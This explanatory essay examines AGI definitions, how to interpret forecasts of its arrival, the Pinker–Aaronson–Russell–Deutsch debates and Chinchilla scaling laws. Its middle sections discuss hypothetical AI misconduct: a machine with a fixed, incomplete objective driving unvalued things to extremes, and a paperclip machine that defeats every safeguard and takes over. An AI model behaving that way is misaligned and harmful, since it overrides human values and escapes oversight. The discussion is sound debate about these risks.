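# Whether engineers are close to building artificial general intelligence, and why forecasts of its date are unreliable

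## What counts as AGI and what a forecast of it says

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could do the intellectual work people do across nearly all fields, unlike one that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Several companies have said they intend to build one, and governments, investors and workers want to know when they might succeed. Published estimates range from "it may already be here" to the next century. Part of that range comes from real disagreement about the technology, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same term for different machines and from readers mistaking a probability for a date.

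The goal of building artificial general intelligence is older than the term. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition to a 1997 discussion of international security. That definition covered systems that match the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Computer scientists adopted the term for a different reason, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. After the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, some of them felt that colleagues were building machines for single tasks and losing sight of the field's original goal.

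### Four separate claims

Someone who says that AGI is coming may mean any of four things:

1. A machine of this kind is possible in principle.
2. Engineers already know a method that leads to one.
3. The method will succeed soon.
4. People will then use the result widely.

Knowing that a technology is possible is different from knowing when it will arrive or how widely it will be used. Fusion powers the sun, so we know it works, and physicists have several candidate designs for a reactor. That doesn't tell us when a reactor will be profitable, and a single working plant would not replace the grid. Similarly, a person can be certain that AGI is possible, because human brains are physical systems, and have no view on whether it will be built in the 2030s.

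In practice, the most trouble comes from confusing the date when AGI is built with the date when it is widely used. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread much faster; ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

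### The definitions that forecasters use

Six definitions account for most of the AGI dates in circulation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published one in its 2018 charter. Two more come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the largest of its kind up to that time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition, written for a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters. The last two come from questions on Metaculus, a website where the public enters forecasts and earns points for accuracy. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* sets the lower bar, which forecasters call "weakly general", and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*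 (2020) sets the higher one.

| Definition | What a machine must do | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the survey by Grace and colleagues | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | Yes on the wording, though respondents may have read it otherwise |
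| Full automation of labour, in the same survey | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | As one unified system: pass a Turing test of modest difficulty, resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90 per cent accuracy, reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, and explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game | No |
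| Metaculus, "first general" | Pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile judges, score highly on a broad set of exam questions and on interview-level programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions | Yes, through the model car |

(In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.)

These tests differ greatly in difficulty. A typical college graduate could pass all four parts of the "weakly general" test, as Metaculus intended. No human could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test, because nobody is a top-decile lawyer, accountant, programmer and translator at once. A system that did all of that work would still fail the institute's test if it cost ten times as much as a person, or if its developer kept it in-house, since the test covers only commercially available systems. The "weakly general" question allows fewer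 than ten SAT papers in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet would struggle to meet that limit, and compliance would be even harder to verify, so the question could stay unresolved long after the ability exists.

HLMI and full automation of labour show how much wording can do. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' combined forecast reached even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest, among other things, that respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and left it out when they read "tasks", or that they took full automation to mean that employers had actually brought the machines in. Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The second misreading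 is evidently an easy one to make, because Sarma and colleagues make it themselves: they describe the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment. (Language models drafted most of their report, and the human researchers then checked and revised it.)

Some researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. METR describes a 2023 Google DeepMind paper with five levels, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the well-educated adult as its standard and scores a system on ten areas of human cognition, including memory and reasoning. A scale of this kind can show that a machine is excellent in one area and poor in another, which a single threshold cannot, but it does not settle which score counts as AGI.

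### How the word has shifted

Companies have loosened the term further. OpenAI has published two definitions that do not match. Its charter's definition concerns paid work, whereas *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans" without specifying any tasks or test. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, issued new principles that focus less on a future AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). When it released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to.

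Two weeks later Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for Scientific American, asked what such a claim could still mean. For decades, whenever a program mastered chess or Go, the field redrew the line between machine and human to keep them apart. Musser says the leading laboratories are now trying to erase that line. He also found that the term had come to combine two ideas, generality and level of ability. Ben Goertzel, who helped champion the term in the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, expected general machines first and superhuman ones later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that many people who now say "AGI" mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. But generality and level of ability are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

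In the older sense, then, AGI already exists, as Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Others don't call today's systems AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent machine should not need to take in the whole internet. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster. That is one user's impression, but it is compatible with nearly everything Agüera y Arcas says. He and Goertzel could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether AGI exists, so an announcement that AGI has arrived conveys very little until the speaker says what counts as AGI.

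### How engineers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The ones discussed here are large language models, which engineers build in stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers gather an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.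 Predicting tokens is hard to do well without learning a good deal about the world, such as the geography needed to complete "the capital of Mongolia is" or the arithmetic needed to complete the last line of a worked sum.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question, so engineers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming jobs with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, a program marks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce what the successful attempts contained. Engineers don't have to show the model how to solve a task, but they do need a way to check the result, which is much easier to provide for code than for a legal strategy or a promising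 research idea.

At this point the weights stay fixed, but engineers can still get better answers by using more computation on each question. The model can write out long intermediate working before answering, or make many attempts, from which a further step picks the best. The same model can therefore do well or badly on a test depending on how much computation the tester allows.

The last piece is the harness, the software around the model. A model by itself only produces text. The harness treats some of that text as commands (run this program, search for this phrase, open this file), carries them out, and feeds the results back to the model as text. It can also store notes and keep this loop going for hours. When a company reports that its model finished a long project, the result depended on the harness and the computing budget as well as the model.

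Engineers choose the text, the tasks and the checks, but they do not write the abilities by hand, as Deep Blue's programmers did for much of its chess. So they certainly know a method for making models of this kind, but researchers dispute whether more of the same method would meet any of the standards in the table.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of AGI is a spread of probability over many years. Take an invented forecaster, Nora, who writes down her view at the end of 2026. She has picked one definition, and she gives these chances that AGI will have arrived by the end of each year:

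| By the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2035 | 2048 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's probability | 10% | 15% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The forecaster's distribution is the full spread of probabilities she gives to possible arrival dates. Her median is 2035, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. Her 10 per cent point is 2027 and her 90 per cent point is 2070, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives after 2070 or never.

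A newspaper would probably report Nora's forecast as "Expert predicts AGI in 2035", which leaves out nearly all the information in it. She gives a 15 per cent chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028, slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die. If AGI arrived in 2028, or still hadn't arrived by the end of 2040, she could fairly say that her forecast had allowed for it. Only a date far earlier or later than she thought likely would count heavily against her.

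Nora's median will also move if nothing happens. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else. She must remove the 15 per cent she had placed on the years now gone and rescale the remaining 85 per cent to total 100. If F(t) is her original probability that AGI arrives by year t, her new probability is (F(t) − 0.15) / 0.85. That equals one half where F(t) is 0.575, which falls in about 2039 on a straight line between her figures for 2035 and 2048. Her median has moved four years later in two uneventful years, though she has not changed her mind about anything, so a forecast that slips in this way can still be consistent.

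Real forecasts take the same form but give different points. By August 2025, about 1,700 people had answered the "first general" question on Metaculus. Their combined median was July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before late November 2027 and a quarter after December 2041. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of year and probability. Half of the researchers, for instance, named the years by which they put the probability at 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The team then fitted a smooth curve through each researcher's three points and averaged the curves.

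Many forecasts also carry a condition. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a researcher who feared a great war could leave it out of the answer. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the median answer was an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If it does come by then, they gave a median year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. The institute's own heading runs the two together as a median forecast of 2050. But half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is below even, and the even-odds year falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, because the two medians come from separate answers.)

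A forecast also depends on its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. For the Forecasting Research Institute, AGI has arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it has, so the panelists are partly forecasting one another's opinions. Under an early version of the "weakly general" question, either a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough, and the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on any disputes. OpenAI's charter has no such rule, and its phrase "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, so a claim to have met that standard is hard to refute.

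Even a forecast with a clear rule may come from a poor forecaster. The usual check is calibration, which means that of all the events to which a person gives a 15 per cent chance, about 15 in 100 should happen. This check needs many settled forecasts. Nora can build up a record on elections or next year's test scores, but her AGI forecast can be settled only once. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A strong record on short-term questions is some reason to listen to her, but nobody has yet been able to measure how far that skill carries over to an unprecedented event that is perhaps decades away.

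## Pinker's case that outcomes cannot be theorised without the engineering

Steven Pinker, an experimental psychologist at Harvard known for his books on language and the mind, doubts that there is anything for AGI forecasters to put a date on. Since at least 2018 he has argued that people who predict what a superintelligent machine would do, whether it ends the human race or cures every disease, are describing something they have imagined and no engineer has designed. "Superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any person, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. Several of Pinker's arguments are much stronger against superintelligence than against AGI.

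Pinker said in *Steven Pinker*, a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that a silicon system could in principle do whatever a human brain does, since he does not think that brains contain a special ingredient. He only doubted that anyone would bother to copy the brain exactly when we already have brains, just as nobody has bothered to make a perfect synthetic substitute for wood.

### The argument, step by step

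Pinker makes his case in pieces, across essays, interviews and debates. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is a mechanism. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published an essay in which Pinker defines it as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball play can be clever under one league's rules and foolish under another's, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
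2. People who write about superintelligence seldom describe a mechanism. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Pinker told Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that one could often replace the word with "magic" and the sentence would read the same.
3. A real machine needs knowledge about the world, and much of it comes only from experiment. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, contrasts such a machine with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. A real machine has to learn about one domain at a time, no faster than events unfold.
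4. Nobody has a design for a machine with general intelligence. The same essay puts the systems of its day "nowhere near" one.
5. A prediction about what such a machine would do therefore has little content, whether it is a prediction of catastrophe or of a golden age, because the forecaster can't specify what the machine knows, what it is for or how it works.

Pinker states the last step of his argument least directly, and the closest statement of it in the 2018 conversation is Fridman's. After Pinker dismisses the fear that a machine would pursue its instructions too literally, Fridman replies that nobody knows how to build such systems, that this can "change overnight", and that for now theorising is very challenging "in either direction", so the imagination runs away with things. Pinker answers "Exactly", but neither phrase is his. The published transcript has no speaker labels, but the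 turns are easy enough to follow, and the person who makes this reply then mentions that he builds autonomous vehicles, which is Fridman's work. "Overnight" would be an odd choice for Pinker, since he later calls a sudden leap to an all-powerful machine "fanciful", though a sudden discovery is different from a sudden leap in power.

Pinker comes close to saying this elsewhere. In *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, a Harvard Gazette interview from February 2023, he dismissed as fantasies a machine that makes us immortal, one that brings world peace and one that takes over the universe. In a later conversation with the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, published by the podcaster Joseph Walker as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker said that the real safety problems will probably become apparent as engineers develop particular systems, and that nobody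 can anticipate many of them earlier. Deutsch was blunter about AGI. He compared an AGI safety researcher to a starship safety researcher, who cannot do much while nobody knows what technology starships will use.

### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

Pinker's most sweeping claim is that the idea of AGI is incoherent, like that of a "general machine". If he is right, forecasts of AGI's date do not refer to any definite event.

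Aaronson answered with an example instead of a definition. He described a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, with thousands of copies of them working together. Aaronson thought most people would call this superintelligence, whatever their theory of intelligence. He did not predict that anyone would build it, and he allowed that it might remain an amusing fantasy for millennia.

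Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for instance, Einstein held that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and Pinker would not consider a machine superintelligent for producing such advice in seconds. This is a fair objection to the idea of all-round wisdom but not to the claim about physics, since a machine would not need sound views on world government to revolutionise physics.

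A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker explained what he meant by "incoherent". Anyone can define Superman's powers and would recognise them on sight, he wrote, but no physiology produces them. He considered superintelligence incoherent in the same sense, meaning that it can't be physically realised. Aaronson replied that an idea can be clear even if physics forbids it, as with a perpetual motion machine, whereas a square circle isn't a clear idea at all. If people would recognise superintelligence when they met it, the remaining question is whether anyone can build it, and Aaronson saw no reason to think the human brain is near the physical limit. The birth canal restricted the brain's size, the body could spare it only so much energy, and a talent for algebraic number theory gave our ancestors no advantage.

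Aaronson's argument is stronger. Forecasters define artificial general intelligence by what a machine does. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks whether a system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which people can check without a theory of intelligence. Because that list of occupations is finite, Pinker's arguments that no machine will be omniscient don't rule out a machine that passes this test, and he has already granted that silicon could match a brain.

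Pinker's warning against extrapolating is more convincing. The writer Sarah Constantin noted that he defends the use of IQ, and in particular the "general factor", a single number that summarises how people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. She asked why that number should stop making sense just above the cleverest human. Pinker compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with good engines tend to have good suspension too, so one score can summarise them, but no one can learn from it how an engine works or what a supervehicle would be. He added that programs from the 1970s could already beat people at several parts of an IQ test but couldn't drive a car or cure a disease. In emails published in Richard Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Pinker called the mistake a folk theory of IQ as a magic potion. The same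 caution applies to a machine's high mark in an exam designed for people.

### The argument from universal computation

Deutsch thinks he can show that AGI is possible without explaining how intelligence works. A universal computer can, with the right program, carry out any computation that any other computer can. A laptop differs from the mathematical ideal, the universal Turing machine, only in that its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. Deutsch proved in earlier work that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that any other quantum computer can, and from this he concludes that it can perform any computation that a physical object can. The universal Turing machine can compute the same functions, though perhaps far more slowly. A brain is a physical object, so some program would make a universal computer do what a brain does.

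In the Walker dialogue, Pinker accepted this in theory but answered that it is not an engineering plan. A program may exist, given arbitrary amounts of time and computing power, but a company can't work out from that what to build. Deutsch replied "Quite so" and said that the bare machine lacks knowledge, which someone has to create before they can write the program.

Universality guarantees that the right program is among the possible ones, but it doesn't help anyone find it, and there are too many to try them all. A string of 1,000 binary digits takes up about as much space as a short sentence, and there are 2^1,000 such strings, or roughly 10^301. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. Most possible programs are far longer than a sentence. Deutsch could therefore be sure that AGI will come one day while seeing no sign that it was near.

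Pinker also asked why anyone would want a single machine for everything, when specialised tools are so much more efficient. Deutsch made the good point that washing machines once had custom electronics that could only run washing machines. Then general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program one than to design a new circuit. Pinker countered that the chip in a washing machine would make a poor games console, and he thought it wrong to keep hoping that ChatGPT would learn to drive. Deutsch has proved right at least about work done in text, where a single language model translates, writes programs and drafts letters, but not yet about driving.

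### How much the pace of experiment limits a fast thinker

Pinker gave Aaronson two reasons why a thousandfold faster scientist would not mean thousandfold faster science. The first was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If we write a theory as a string of binary digits, each extra digit doubles the number of candidates, so a machine that checks them a thousand times faster can handle theories only about ten digits longer (2^10 is 1,024). In the comments, Aaronson raised an objection that seems hard to answer. His simulated Einstein doesn't check every candidate. By assumption, he has Einstein's own knack for finding promising ones, and he runs faster.

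Pinker's other reason is that particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials produce data only at the pace of real-world events. Suppose a ten-year drug project takes four years of thinking and six years of waiting for trials. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the four years to about a day and a half, but the project would still take six years. Ten years of work on a theorem that needed no experiments would shrink to less than four days. The limit is therefore severe in medicine but nearly absent in pure mathematics. Software is in between, because its experiments run on computers and researchers can buy more computers.

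This is a strong argument against stories in which a machine learns everything within days of being switched on. Deutsch agrees, and thinks a runaway machine is one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario, because a machine would have to do experiments to get better hardware. But the argument is much less relevant to AGI as most forecasters define it. Human scientists wait for the same trials, so a machine could match them at every stage of the work even if it always had to wait too.

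### Reasoning about a machine nobody has designed

Russell accepted in the Future of Life Institute conversation that intelligence has no single scale, and said that chimpanzees are better than humans at remembering long numbers. He proposed approaching generality by starting from a problem that machines have already solved, such as the board game Go, which programs play far better than any human. Researchers could then list the features that make Go easier than life, and ask what it would take to remove each one without making the decisions worse.

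| | In Go | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| What the player can see | The whole board | Only part of what matters; the player must infer the rest |
| The rules | Known in advance | Largely unknown; the player must learn them along the way |
| Choices at each moment | A couple of hundred legal moves | Some 600 muscles, each able to act perhaps ten times a second |
| Length | A couple of hundred moves | Plans that last for years |

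The last two rows together make an enormous difference. Six hundred muscles acting ten times a second make 6,000 elementary actions a second, or about 190 billion a year, so a ten-year plan involves nearly two trillion. People cope by planning in larger units, such as "do a PhD", and Russell thought that AI researchers had little idea how to give machines that ability. He argued that if researchers removed all these restrictions, they would approach a system that makes better decisions than people in war or business. He called this conceivable but "not necessarily" plausible.

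This is a better way to think about AGI than treating intelligence as a single quantity to be increased. It partly meets Pinker's demand for a mechanism, because each row describes a definite problem and researchers can tell whether they have solved it. But they can't use it to predict a date, because nobody knew how long each row would take and Russell said he probably had a couple more to add. He was reasonably confident of superintelligent AI by the end of the century, but said that it needed major breakthroughs whose timing was very hard to predict. Researchers also couldn't tell from the rows which route engineers would take. The language models that now dominate the field began with predicting text, which is not an obvious next step after Go.

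Russell also defended discussing failures before a design is final. Nuclear engineers ask early what would happen if the molten sodium in a proposed reactor met the water on the turbine side, because the answer may change the design. Russell was worried about machines that optimise a fixed objective. If the objective omits something people care about, the machine may push that thing to an extreme whenever this helps it achieve the objective. A list of human values would probably not mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. The argument applies to any machine with a fixed and incomplete objective, so Russell didn't need the design of a particular machine to make it.

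Pinker objected that the familiar examples, such as a machine that gives everyone tumours to study cancer, are nothing like ordinary safety engineering. He said a machine that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would be stupid, and no engineer would give it control of a dam without testing it first. Russell answered that even a thousand goals combine into one ranking of possible futures, and that this ranking can still leave things out. He added that testing has limits too, since Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuits. He also recalled an online exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had said that only an extremely stupid person would deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective on a global scale. When Russell asked about click-through, the objective of getting users to click, LeCun replied that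 Facebook had dropped it years earlier because it was the wrong objective.

The Facebook case supports Russell, and it involved a simple program that fell far short of general intelligence. It means that one can say something useful about a whole class of machines before anyone has settled the details of one. It does not make human extinction likely, and Russell himself thought extinction not particularly plausible, partly because early warnings would probably give people time to act.

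### Ignorance counts against reassurance too

If we can't say much about a machine without knowing how it works, we can't say with confidence that it is harmless or far away. Pinker doesn't always apply this limit to his own predictions. In the essay that Aaronson published, he wrote that there will be no AGI, only "better and better gadgets". He told the Harvard Gazette that we "probably always will have" devices that exceed people at some challenges and not at others. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he put runaway robots among the threats with "infinitesimal probabilities".

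These are bold forecasts. Pinker uses the word "always", yet he also cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that found even the best forecasters fall to about chance some five years out. He told Deutsch that putting a number on one's confidence can be reasonable, but that in cases of spectacular ignorance it is in effect picking numbers at random. Calling a probability "infinitesimal" also places it within a range of numbers, and that needs as much support as an estimate of 10 or 50 per cent.

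Some of Pinker's scepticism is still justified despite this objection. Adding details to a story makes it less likely, because each detail may be false. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the probability of the catastrophe is about 3 per cent. So Pinker is right to doubt stories in which a paperclip machine misreads its orders, defeats every safeguard and takes over the planet. But the same reasoning doesn't justify assigning a low probability to the much broader claim that machines will be able to do most intellectual work. Someone who knows nothing about how engineers will build AGI should spread the probability of its arrival over many years, including some in the near future and some very far off.

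Pinker also objects less to missing mechanisms when the predicted outcome is pleasant. In 2020 he looked forward to machines that would pick fruit, make beds and lift elderly people onto the toilet so they could keep living at home. He would presumably reply that these are tools for particular, known jobs. That difference is real, but by relying on it he would concede that people can sensibly discuss what a machine would do, and what would follow, before anyone knows how to build it.

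### The wall that deep learning was going to hit

Pinker and Russell agreed in 2020 that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had limits. Russell expected perhaps another decade of useful progress, but thought researchers would "hit a wall" unless they brought back older ideas such as explicit knowledge and logical reasoning. Pinker said that in some ways they had already hit it. His evidence was that digital assistants couldn't understand "without" or "not". Someone who asked for music players without a camera got a long list of players that discussed their cameras, and someone who asked for fast food that wasn't McDonald's got the nearest McDonald's.

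Today's chatbots handle both requests easily, using neural networks trained on far more text, which is largely the approach that both men expected to stall. Pinker had also argued that curing cancer by deep learning would require training a system on something like 60 million other diseases and their cures. That was a reasonable description of a program that learns one task from labelled examples. A language model instead learns from text about everything and can then attempt tasks for which nobody assembled a training set, though that doesn't guarantee it will cure cancer. Pinker had asked other people to specify the mechanism, but here he specified one himself, and his conclusion lost its support when engineers moved to another.

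Russell's forecast from the same conversation is harder to reconcile with Pinker's thesis. He predicted that machines would achieve a simplified understanding of language within the decade, through a combination of deep learning, probabilistic programming and symbolic methods. He was right about the ability but mostly wrong about the method. One success could be luck, but he did forecast an outcome without knowing the engineering.

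Pinker's own view changed quickly. In June 2022 he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, to answer email or write a legal brief, except as a demonstration. By February 2023 he was telling the Harvard Gazette that perhaps people shouldn't pay an expensive lawyer for a will that a program could generate. He said he would not have guessed what such a system could do. But he also reported that ChatGPT, told that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., could not say whether she was alive at noon. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes Aaronson's admission that he, too, had "utterly failed" to predict deep learning's rise.

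Some of what the sceptics noticed is still true. Pinker described the AI of the time as confined to problems with huge training sets, an immediate and precise measure of success, an unchanging environment and no need for step-by-step reasoning. Models now write out long chains of working, so the last restriction no longer holds. The measure of success still matters a lot, because reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers. Russell was partly right too, since the harness often lets a model run ordinary programs, which follow explicit rules as older AI did.

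Pinker's demand for a mechanism was hardest to meet when there was no serious candidate for a method of building AGI. Now there is at least one, and people can reason about specifics such as what its training rewards, which tasks lack a reliable check, and how much more computing a gain in accuracy requires. They may reason badly, but they have an actual method to reason about. If AGI turns out to need a method that nobody has thought of, his objection still applies in full to the resulting machine.

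In a recent letter, Pinker repeats that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the plain sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point this intelligence will exceed ours. He also accuses Pinker of having found further progress implausible at every stage. That is too harsh, since Pinker said in 2023 that language models would improve, though he doubted they would do so exponentially. Alexander's comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-6 is hard to dispute and needs no deep theory of intelligence, but it covers only models that already exist. To show that a later model will exceed people, he needs a reason to expect the gains to continue that far, and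 that reason has to come from how engineers improve the models, not from the word "intelligence".

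## Whether engineers have a method that leads to AGI

The best evidence that engineers have a method is that they can roughly estimate how much better a language model will get at predicting text when they make it larger and train it on more text. They do this with scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many smaller training runs. Critics reply that better text prediction won't lead to AGI, however accurate it gets, and they name several abilities that they think it leaves out.

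### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Google DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average penalty per token. N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure what follows "My favourite colour is"). The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

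Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Their analysis implied that a model a quarter of that size, trained on about four times as much text, would make better use of the same computing budget. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would lower that to about 1.81. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so this improvement would require about a hundred times as much. The loss is calculated with natural logarithms, so a loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent,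 and 1.81 means about 16 per cent.

The drop is small, but it halves the part of the loss above the floor E, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve it again, to about 0.06. Engineers can therefore keep making steady progress, but each halving takes about a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded β too heavily and that its fitting program had stopped too early. One of the original paper's lead researchers confirmed that the program had stopped too early. The published constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected constants imply about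 20, which is what Chinchilla used.

| Constants | Floor (E) | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with ten times the parameters and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

With the corrected constants, no model of any size would reach 1.81, which the published ones give for a model only ten times larger. (The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, so this could change again.)

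The advice on how to divide a computing budget has held up much better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15 per cent, but the ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms from the same chart that parameters and text should grow together. It also puts the uncertainty in that result at more than forty times what Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

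The formula does worse at forecasting. In a test reported in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. Its predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in computation between the smaller and larger runs grew. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend the curve to a machine far larger than today's.

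### Why a lower loss doesn't tell us what a model can do

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are routine. A model would have to follow the whole plot of a detective novel to predict the murderer's name on the last page, but getting that name right would barely change the average over 100,000 tokens. A large improvement in reasoning can therefore lower the loss only slightly, and a model could also lower its loss by getting better at something unimportant, such as the layout of web pages.

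Researchers have tried to find scaling laws for particular tasks, with mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed the existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance followed a clean trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. On some tasks, performance stays near zero and then jumps, and on others larger models do worse.

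Still, a model's loss is related to its abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that two models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. So engineers who lower the loss can expect a more capable model, but they often have to build it to find out what it can do. Training after pretraining also makes abilities harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that it can substantially change a model's performance on tasks even when the pretraining computation stays the same.

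### What reinforcement learning has added

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from this later training. Researchers found in 2022 that models did better at arithmetic and other reasoning when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Others then sampled several chains of steps and took the most common answer, or trained a model on its own successful chains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents these methods as forerunners of today's reasoning models, which engineers train with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

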